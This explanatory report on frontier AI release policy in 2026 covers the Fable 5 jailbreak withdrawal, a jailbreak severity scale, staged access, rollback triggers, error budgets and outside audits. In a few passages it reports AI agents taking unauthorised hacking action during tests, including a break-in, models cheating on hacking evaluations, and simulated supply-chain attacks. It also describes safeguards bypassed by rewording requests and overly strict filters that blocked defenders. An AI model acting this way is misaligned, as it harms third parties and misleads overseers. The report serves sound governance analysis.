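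Continuous defence worked better at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how it used AI to detect the attack in its security records, then closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines. AI also helped it to analyse more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions within hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first had refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so a victim also benefited from released weights that cannot be recalled from criminals.

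### What release gates also miss

A gate at release would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of it. The agents were taking the kind of test that developers use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the threshold method created some of the danger. AISI had the same problem and disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

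OpenAI has since moved one check earlier, so Astra and similar models must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them internally. That would catch some dangerous models sooner, but it would not cover training, when the agents left their first notes in May.

The tests used to decide whether to release a model can also give the wrong result. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, which makes the scores harder to trust. Before releasing Astra on 3 September, OpenAI found that it stayed within its authorised tasks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Both findings may be correct, because the two organisations tested different situations.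 But AISI published its result after Astra's release, so any response had to come through monitoring, repair or tighter access.

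## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over one jailbreak

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government responded to a jailbreak of the model by restricting access so tightly that the model was off the market for more than two weeks. Anthropic saw the jailbreak as a small flaw of the kind that people find after every release and developers then patch. The government acted as though the flaw showed that Anthropic should not have released the model.

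### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which draws on both methods. It requires CISA to issue new directives on defending federal computers, and the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which government and industry can coordinate finding vulnerabilities and distributing patches.

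The order's pre-release process applies to "covered frontier models", those whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold. The threshold is based on a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have crossed it. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

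The order does not specify what happens if officials dislike what they find during those 30 days. Under one clause, the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 was for the partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to defend their systems. Nobody disputed that the underlying model was good at hacking, so the case for releasing Fable 5 rested on its safeguards.

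On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model. The voluntary framework was not due for another seven weeks.

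The directive followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found that rewording a request could get Fable to identify vulnerabilities in code and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and the National Cyber Director, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and hosts its models, but also competes with it.

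On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 back to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, returned first, but only to a vetted group of just over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

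### The government's fear and Anthropic's comparison

The government did not publish the directive or the evidence behind it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The best guide to the government's reasoning is what its officials told reporters and wrote online.

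They mainly feared that hostile users could get past Fable's safeguards and use its hacking skills. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic disputes that account. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

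The argument for caution is sensible. If a release depends on safeguards, evidence that somebody has bypassed them should reopen the decision, and in the first hours nobody could be sure what else the technique would unlock. Anthropic could also restore the model later, but a serious break-in would be irreversible. The case for waiting until defences improved is less convincing, because maintainers were so slow to fix the flaws Anthropic had reported that a few more weeks would have left most of them unpatched.

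Anthropic's reply concerned marginal risk. The company gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, and several less capable than Fable found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested could write the one exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. An attacker therefore gained nothing from jailbreaking Fable for these tasks.

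This is strong evidence about those tasks but weaker evidence about the technique. Amazon's researchers had used code with known flaws and flaws they had planted, and a test that weak models pass cannot show how a stronger one would do on harder code. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, agreed that nobody could give Fable the entire Linux kernel and get back a list of all its bugs, and said Amazon did not claim otherwise. A published test of the same wording on difficult, unfamiliar code would have been better evidence than either side's assurances.

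Some people doubted that security was the real motive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company insisted on limits to military use of its models. Senator Mark Warner said the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motives, CyberScoop reported. But the quick settlement suggests that officials had at least some concerns that a technical fix could address.

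### The security professionals' letter

Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included heads of security at large companies and the founder of Google's main programme for testing open-source software.

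The signatories argued that the jailbreak only let people review code for flaws, which is routine defensive work, and that even the exploit demonstration helped security teams understand what they have to protect. They also argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so attackers would soon have similar tools whatever the US government did. They wanted rules based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, with no more restriction than public safety required. Stamos feared that American companies would now avoid building models that could do defensive research.

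SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported that two critics found the letter inconsistent. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the directive, objected that some signatories were playing down a danger they had stressed before. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because only Glasswing members had access.

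The criticism is partly right. The signatories described these models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at hacking, yet said the government had taken the best models away from defenders. If other models are nearly as good, neither attackers nor defenders gain much from Fable. The argument that the withdrawal hurt defenders is stronger for Mythos 5. Its users were vetted defenders with fuller access to its hacking skills. They lost access too, although the reported jailbreak was of Fable. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first programme for rewarding bug reports, asked the government to restore access for Glasswing members as well as the public.

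### The repair

Anthropic repaired the safeguards much as a software company would patch a bug. Its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also raises more false alarms. When it blocks a request, the user is notified and the request is passed to Opus 4.8.

Those false alarms added to the ones Anthropic had already chosen to accept. It had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak would have to get through this safety margin before it reached anything dangerous. Anthropic said the reported technique got into the margin but not past it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* said the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, even before the repair.

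According to a list Anthropic has published, the classifiers should block requests with little defensive value, such as writing ransomware, and requests to develop exploits or break into networks, which security professionals make every day. A large share of low-risk requests falls within the safety margin. These include requests to find vulnerabilities that other models can already find, so the same request can move from the high-risk group to the low-risk one when a competitor releases a better model.

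Honest programmers bear much of the cost of such a repair. In July Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were already strong on the day the government acted. The public has had to rely on Anthropic's summary of the findings. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent to two White House officials on 26 June, concerned reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results.

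### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The two sides had no shared way to describe how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can do as much with tools they already have | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
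| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The user needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The first two axes describe what an attacker gets, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem. Capability gain is about skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation is about skill at using AI models, so a technique can score high on one and low on the other.

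The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: 0 (none, or "informational"), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessor stops there and rates it level 0, however easy or well known it is.

The assessor may use judgement to raise the calculated level but never to lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: the technique has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with others.

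The rule matters because adding scores can rank techniques wrongly. In an invented example where every axis runs from 0 to 4, a secret technique that gives experts a great deal of help with one kind of attack might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6, while a public trick that helps only slightly but works everywhere might score 1 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 12. The second deserves a quick repair, but a foreign intelligence service that discovered the first could do far more damage with it. Judgement can correct that ranking by raising the first.

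The rule does much less to stop a company from rating its own failures too low. A company that wants a low rating can give a low score for capability gain at the start instead of lowering the final level. By Anthropic's account of the Fable jailbreak, weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, which would make the capability gain zero and the jailbreak level 0. That rating may well be right, but it depends almost entirely on a comparison that Anthropic ran itself.

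### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in the widely used software Log4j. In two hypothetical cases set in December 2021, when the flaw first became known, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, which no other tool can do. The attacker gains a great deal, so the jailbreak counts as serious.

In the third case, which takes place today, somebody jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the same flaw. The model does the same thing as in the first two cases, but Log4Shell is now public knowledge and every vulnerability scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is level 0.

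The Log4j flaw received a CVSS severity score of 10 out of 10, according to *Log4shell*, a paper on its effects. Better scanners do not lower that score, which still matters to anyone running an unpatched copy of Log4j. The jailbreak score instead helps decide how urgently an AI developer needs to act. It is more like EPSS because it changes with events. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with both systems.

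Scoring jailbreaks this way avoids panic over abilities that everyone already has. But a jailbreak's severity rating can also fall without anyone fixing it. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, the capability gain from jailbreaking Fable falls, although attackers have more help than before. Koessler and colleagues' worry about marginal risk applies here too, so a government using the scale would need to track the total danger separately.

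### Who reports and who judges

Outsiders can publish their own severity scores for flaws in ordinary software, as they did for the Ghost flaw, but AI developers mostly grade jailbreaks themselves. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 3 August 2026) objects that developers use unpublished criteria and have reason to play down the results, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack.

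They also complain about what happens before the grading. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to such weapons, but researchers must first sign agreements that can keep their findings secret indefinitely, even after the company fixes the flaw. It is also unclear whether researchers may warn another company whose models have the same weakness.

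On the proposed scale, a jailbreak that a trusted finder keeps confidential gets zero for discoverability, so a company can lower the score by requiring silence. The lower score is justified as long as nobody else finds the technique, which is hard to know.

After the withdrawal, Anthropic opened a programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable. Anybody can submit a jailbreak without a secrecy agreement, publish it at a time coordinated with the company, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic does not pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the programme but suspect that Anthropic created it because of government pressure, since the company kept its stricter terms for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons.

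They would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected developer and publish statistics on repair times. CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and could gain from more outside testing. But the proposal would also have helped in June, because an independent body could have told officials how serious the Amazon finding was before they had to decide whether to believe the company or a competitor.

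### Zero jailbreaks or a limit on severity

Anthropic warned that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, all leading developers would have to stop releasing models. A calculation with invented numbers supports this. Suppose that a model's safeguards stop 99.9 per cent of jailbreaking techniques, and that people try 5,000 different ones after its release. If the techniques succeed or fail independently, the chance that none of them works is

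0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = about 0.7 per cent.

If people try only 500 techniques, the chance rises to about 61 per cent. A standard of zero jailbreaks would therefore favour models that few people attack and give developers a reason to discourage outside testing.

Such a standard may still be defensible for the worst dangers. If a single jailbreak could lead to an epidemic, and no safeguard is perfect, it may be right not to offer the public a model with that biological ability at all. This argument does not apply to finding software flaws that cheaper models also find.

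The government probably never held Anthropic to a standard of zero jailbreaks. Sacks described a demand to fix one jailbreak, and officials lifted the controls after a repair that still lets a small share of attempts through. In practice, their standard was closer to repair on demand, with the model off the market until the repair was ready. Software companies would find this very strict, because customers normally keep using a program while they wait for a patch.

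A severity-based standard would have let Fable stay on sale while Anthropic trained the new classifier. It would require a much faster reaction to a public, universal jailbreak that gave experts new abilities at the first attempt. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids, Anthropic promises to start putting temporary protections in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It does not specify how severe a jailbreak must be before it should withdraw the model. Unless someone sets that level in advance, a severity scale can help decide which jailbreaks to fix first but cannot replace a rule for whether a model should be available.

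### Why critics called it licensing

The withdrawal affected other companies at once. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after the government asked it to limit the launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

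The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the fullest version of this criticism. It argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that the government had forced one company's models off the market before asking a rival to hold back, so the rival could hardly treat the request as optional. On this view, a company now needs permission to release a leading model, whatever the executive order says.

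A normal licensing system also specifies what applicants must do. Transformer thinks truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called this intervention the worst version of it because officials acted after the release and without formal tests or agreed thresholds. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

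The legal basis was unclear too. The Commerce Department most likely relied on its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That power covers activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and the department has used it regularly for chip exports to China, but never so broadly. The executive order could not have supplied the authority. Another Just Security article argues that the president could not lawfully create mandatory licensing without relying on an existing law or a new one from Congress.

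The government's defenders can point out that the controls lasted only 18 days and that OpenAI agreed to its limits. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to secrecy, which would let a president favour one company over another without anyone noticing. By August, researchers had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, apparently a more serious failure than Fable's. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether officials judged the two cases by the same measure.

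The administration says it completed the voluntary framework on 1 August, but it did not publish the text. A month later the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text, the list of participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would directly affect safety testing, because Britain's AISI was among the bodies that had tried to break Fable's safeguards before its release.

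## Designs that combine gates with continuous defence

Before the US government acted on the Fable jailbreak, nobody had agreed on any step between leaving the model on sale and shutting it off. Five designs could provide such steps by combining a decision before release with repair afterwards.

Under staged access, a developer gives a capability to vetted users first and widens access later. A readiness gate makes a release depend on how fast the developer can detect a problem, fix it and withdraw the model. Rollback triggers are limits set in advance, and the developer narrows access when monitoring shows that one has been crossed. An error budget sets how much safeguard failure is allowed before the developer must stop widening access. Outside oversight gives people who do not work for the developer a part in these decisions.

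| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence | Way back | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | A model shows a dangerous ability | The developer, sometimes with a government | Users' identity, work and security; misuse at earlier stages | Move users to a lower tier or remove them | Defenders run out of time, or a criminal gets a vetted account |
| Readiness gate | A planned release or expansion | A safety committee with outside observers | Timed, unannounced drills | Stay at the current stage | The drills are too easy |
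| Rollback triggers | A monitoring figure passes its limit | Software narrows access and people restore it | Flagged accounts, jailbreak reports, checks on classifiers | Restore access after a repair and a test | Monitors miss the problem, or false alarms shut out honest users |
| Error budget | Hours of severe exposure exceed the allowance | Nobody at the time, because the rule is fixed beforehand | A log of when each incident began and ended | Resume once old incidents drop out of the count | The developer undercounts the hours |
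| Outside oversight | A release, a serious incident or a fixed date | A regulator, advised by auditors | Confidential records and the outsiders' own tests | Lift restrictions after a new review | Auditors are scarce or depend on the developer for income |

### Staged access through Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

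The choice of partners mattered more than their number. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, so a small group of partners could spread much of the model's benefit without giving others access to it. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimates that a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people.

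Anthropic later gave more defenders access to the model's results, but not direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code, but receive only a list of flaws and suggested patches. They cannot give the model instructions, so a criminal with an account could not ask it for an exploit. The list would still help a criminal who submitted someone else's code. Anthropic intends the tool for code that customers own, but ownership is hard to check when anyone can copy an open-source program.

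Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered direct access in three tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a flaw is real. Red Team Access, for up to 75 people in an organisation, adds exploit development and authorised penetration testing. Specialized Access, for up to 25, covers testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Most members must let Anthropic keep records of their use to look for abuse.

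Vetting can delay or exclude legitimate users and still give access to the wrong people. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but Red Team reviews currently take longer. The Frontier Model Forum warns that small organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements. Applicants can forge credentials or change jobs, and a legitimate company may employ a criminal.

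Glasswing also lacked a published test for moving to the next stage. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 seven days later. The safeguards may have been almost ready on 2 June, and they turned out to be very strict, but outsiders could not tell what had changed in that week. If a developer publishes the conditions for each stage in advance, outsiders can check its decisions against them.

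### Adaptation buffers

The head start that Glasswing gave defenders will end when similar models become available to everyone. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls such a head start an adaptation buffer. She argues that governments should focus on using this time well instead of trying to keep dangerous abilities permanently scarce.

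Toner argues that the first company to reach a new level of ability spends a great deal, but reproducing that level soon becomes much cheaper. Within a couple of years, something that needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip in a laptop. A government that wanted to keep the ability from everyone would therefore have to watch more and more people, with less and less success. Toner compares this to a world where nuclear weapons needed steadily less uranium, until officials had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land.

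She would use the buffer to make society harder to attack. For hacking, that could mean training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new AI abilities into common security software and planning how to recover from a large attack. She also supports modest delays to the release of open models and better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, because both lengthen the buffer.

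A longer buffer does little good if defenders are slow to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model finds 1,200 serious flaws and that maintainers fix 100 a month. After a six-month buffer, 600 remain. Extending the buffer to eight months reduces that to 400, while doubling the repair rate leaves none after six.

Glasswing's experience suggests that the rate of patching is the larger problem. In May Anthropic reported that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, presumably not counting the many still unpatched. Two weeks is short compared with the six or seven months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. But maintainers had thousands of reports to handle, and most of the reported open-source flaws still had no known patch in November. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund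 pays in credits for Anthropic's models, which can help write patches, but people still have to review them.

Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make already published models much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators could be unable to change their habits in time. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to new weapons, but none of dealing with machines that are more capable than humans and act against their makers' wishes.

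### A readiness gate

A developer that plans to repair problems after release should be able to show beforehand that it can do so in time. The condition for passing a readiness gate could be

time to detect + time to decide + time to cut off access < time to serious harm.

Capability tests help to estimate how long a developer has to stop an attacker. OpenAI's Astra needed 29 hours to build a chain of exploits that broke out of a browser's sandbox. The developer of a similar model might have about a day to stop a criminal who had got past its safeguards, and less if the criminal needed only a simpler exploit.

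Suppose monitors notice the misuse after 8 hours, staff take 5 hours to confirm it and decide what to do, and closing the account takes an hour. The total of 14 hours is fast enough. If confirmation took 22 hours on a holiday weekend, the total would be 31 hours, and the criminal would have his exploit before the account was closed. A developer that measured only its average response time would wrongly pass the gate, because its response on holiday weekends would be too slow.

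The result also no longer holds once the model improves. If the next version can build the same exploit in ten hours, a 14-hour response is too slow, even though the security team is as good as before. A readiness gate therefore cannot replace capability tests.

Drills would supply most of the evidence. Outside testers could try a new jailbreak on the live service without warning the staff on duty, while an observer timed the response. They could also secretly switch off a classifier for some test accounts to see how long the developer takes to notice. A drill that timed only how fast an engineer fixes a known problem would not have revealed the long-unnoticed gap in Anthropic's classifiers, or the weak response to OpenAI's first alert before the Hugging Face break-in.

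Developers also need to practise withdrawing models. In June Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 quickly, but only by cutting off every user. A good drill would test whether the developer can cut off one group of users while still serving the rest.

### Rollback triggers

Even unchanged safeguards can weaken after release, because attackers learn new ways around them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers track how accurately their systems detect misuse, how often those systems block malicious requests and how complex attacks are becoming. A rollback trigger specifies what happens when such a measure crosses a set limit. For example, if more than 1 per cent of test attacks get through, new users might lose access to exploit development until engineers have repaired the classifier.

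Anthropic's access programme already includes a small automatic trigger of this kind. If an organisation in one of the two higher tiers exceeds its limit on users in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose the extra abilities until it is back within the limit. For misuse, Anthropic instead reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its discretion. Discretion allows for unusual cases, but it also lets a company put off acting against an important customer.

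False alarms make fully automatic suspension risky. In an invented programme with 10,000 vetted accounts, five belong to criminals. The monitor flags 80 per cent of the criminals each month and 0.5 per cent of the honest users. That produces

4 criminals + about 50 honest users = 54 flagged accounts,

so only about 7 per cent of the suspended users would be criminals. Some of the other 50 might lose access in the middle of an attack on their own company. A milder response would move flagged accounts to a lower tier at once, where they could still investigate an attack but not write exploits, and have a person review each one within hours.

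Criminals could also abuse a trigger that affects everybody. If they knew that a public jailbreak would shut the model down, they could publish one just before an attack and deprive defenders of their tools. Separate triggers for each tier reduce this danger. Software can often narrow access safely on its own, but people should check that the repair works before they widen access again.

### An error budget for safeguards

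Operators of an online service can stop releasing features once the service has used up its allowed downtime. A similar rule for an AI model could count the hours in which outsiders could use a jailbreak that gives attackers substantial new abilities. The severity scale that Anthropic drafted after the Fable withdrawal could help decide which jailbreaks are severe enough to count.

Suppose the developer sets an illustrative allowance of 48 hours of incidents in any 30 days. Incidents on 4 March and 12 March last 18 hours each, for a total of 36 hours, so the developer may continue to admit new users. A third 18-hour incident on 23 March brings the total to 54 hours and halts expansion. Existing users keep their access and engineers continue repairs, but nobody new gets the riskiest abilities and the developer does not launch a stronger model. In early April the first incident drops out of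 the 30-day period, the total falls back to 36 hours, and expansion can resume.

The rule would reward quick repair, since the same three incidents would use only 18 hours if the developer closed each in six hours. It would also settle the argument over whether to release before a profitable launch is near, when safety staff might lose it.

The measured exposure to a jailbreak depends on when counting starts. If a jailbreak circulates privately for ten days before the developer notices it, and the repair then takes six hours, the exposure is 246 hours. A developer that starts counting at detection would record six hours. It would also have less reason to look for jailbreaks, because each discovery could delay its next product. Outsiders should therefore estimate the starting time from the developer's logs, and jailbreaks that the developer's own testers find first should not count.

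An error budget suits only harms that are bounded and roughly interchangeable. If each hour of exposure leads to about $100,000 of fraud, 48 hours cost $4.8 million, and a company could compensate the victims. Now suppose that each hour carries a 0.01 per cent chance of a deadly epidemic. A developer that used its full allowance every month would have 576 hours of exposure in a year, and the chance of an epidemic would be

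1 − 0.9999⁵⁷⁶ = about 5.6 per cent.

It would never have broken the rule. Reducing the allowance to zero would turn the budget into an ordinary gate, where any failure stops expansion. Hacking falls between these cases, because most attacks do limited damage but a few could disable hospitals or a power grid. A budget for hacking would at least need a separate rule that stops access immediately for the worst jailbreaks, even if hours remain in the budget.

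### Outside oversight before and after release

A developer could run all of these designs alone and judge its own success. The table compares four ways of involving outsiders.

| Scheme | Before release | After release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Risk assessment, report to the regulator and usually an outside evaluation | Monitoring, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The European Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall under the AI Act |
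| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | None |
| White House accord | Safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | None, because the commitments are voluntary |
| Amodei's November 2026 proposals | Compulsory risk assessments and outside tests | Evaluators who work inside the company, and a wait before new models assist AI research | Government could block risky training |

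The EU Code for general-purpose AI comes closest to fully combining gates with repair. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most powerful models. They define levels of risk in advance, and if a model's risk becomes unacceptable after release, they have to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. They also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. However, each company defines its own levels, so two signatories can reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

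California's SB 53 is mainly a way to get evidence from AI companies. As Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026), the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. This is a sensible start for a government that doesn't yet know what to require, but officials who discover a serious problem cannot use SB 53 to keep the model off the market.

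Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed under the White House accord to hire auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know exactly what those standards require.

The proposals in Amodei's November essay would extend oversight further inside the companies. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, could see problems that never appear in a report on a finished product. Such access would have been useful in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI never intended to release the most destructive model. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

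The best-known part of the plan is a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it for the company's own AI research. The wait would not delay a public release. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both waiting periods in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and the 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that the inadequacy of the 14-day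 offer left him nearly speechless.

These criticisms are strong if the wait is meant to slow AI down. It is more useful as time to test a model before it works on its successors, because a mistake at that stage could carry over into later systems. Even for testing, 14 days looks short, since OpenAI needed four weeks to assess and release Astra.

All four schemes need people who can do the checking. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits that state the conditions each conclusion depends on, so that the conclusion lapses if those conditions change. Auditors would occasionally review a company's management in depth, carry out extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily. They would grade each audit on a four-level scale by how much it relies on the company's word. At the highest level,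 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related complaint that a plan from OpenAI explained how federal rules would override state laws in much more detail than how anyone would measure risks or who would assess them. Keeping auditors independent is another difficulty. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that under a proposal Anthropic published in June, evaluators could have no financial ties to the developer, and a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator.

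### Three releases compared

A company that hosts a model with strong hacking skills can use all five designs. It could first give access to the maintainers of widely used software and let outsiders time its response before each expansion. Rollback triggers would limit the damage from a stolen account, and an error budget would slow the expansion if jailbreaks became frequent. The company could release the model with imperfect safeguards because it could improve them for every user at once and most of the likely harm would be bounded. Capability tests would still determine how quickly access expands, since a model that can attack within minutes leaves no time for detection.

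The choice changes if the company publishes the same model's weights, because it can't control downloaded copies. The model would fail any readiness gate that relies on the company being able to withdraw it. A severe jailbreak would also stay open permanently, so it would use up a 48-hour error budget, which would never recover.

Staged access can still help before publication, since the developer could give the model to defenders first and watch how quickly they fix the flaws it finds. But the final decision is a single gate, and the developer should test the version that criminals will use. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. How often the original model refuses harmful requests is therefore weak evidence of its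 risk once anyone can modify it. Publication may be reasonable if equally capable models are already available, or if the most important targets no longer have flaws the model can find. Neither condition depends on the developer's ability to repair the model afterwards.

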